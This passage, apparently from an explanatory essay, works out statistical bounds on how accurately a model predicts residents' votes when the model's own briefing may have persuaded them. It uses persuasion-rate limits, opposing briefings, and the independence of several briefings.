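| 0.25 | 73% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 75% |

Even a loose limit on the briefing's influence is useful when agreement is very high. If 95% of residents agree and the briefing could have persuaded at most half of those who would have disagreed, the model is at least 90% accurate. The limit has to apply to the people the model would have got wrong, who may be easier to persuade than the average resident.

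Persuasion research more easily provides a lower limit on s, which can show that a briefing was influential, but the city needs an upper limit to show that its model was accurate. Jun and Lee's *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) shows that the average effect of a message gives only a lower limit on the persuasion rate, unless one assumes that messages never backfire. The paper calculates these lower limits for earlier studies of voter turnout and finds them smaller than the persuasion rates that an influential survey had reported.

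The remaining condition is that independent sources converge, which is most informative when some of them argue against the prediction. Suppose 80% of residents vote as predicted after the model's briefing, and 70% of similar residents do so after a briefing that argues against the model's prediction for them. If neither briefing backfires, the first can only have added matches and the second can only have removed them. The model's accuracy about how residents would have voted without a briefing must then be between 70% and 80%. Without the second briefing, the agreement rate would give only the upper limit.

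Sources that don't oppose the prediction can also help if their influence is independent. Suppose we knew how one resident would vote after each of three briefings, each with a 0.6 chance of bringing her to the predicted judgement. If these chances are independent, all three briefings would bring her over only 22% of the time. Three matches are then about 1.5 times as likely if accuracy is 90% as if it is 50%, compared with 1.2 times for a single match. But if the briefings come from models that learned from the same text and make the same arguments, whatever persuades her once may persuade her every time, and three matches could be no stronger evidence than one.
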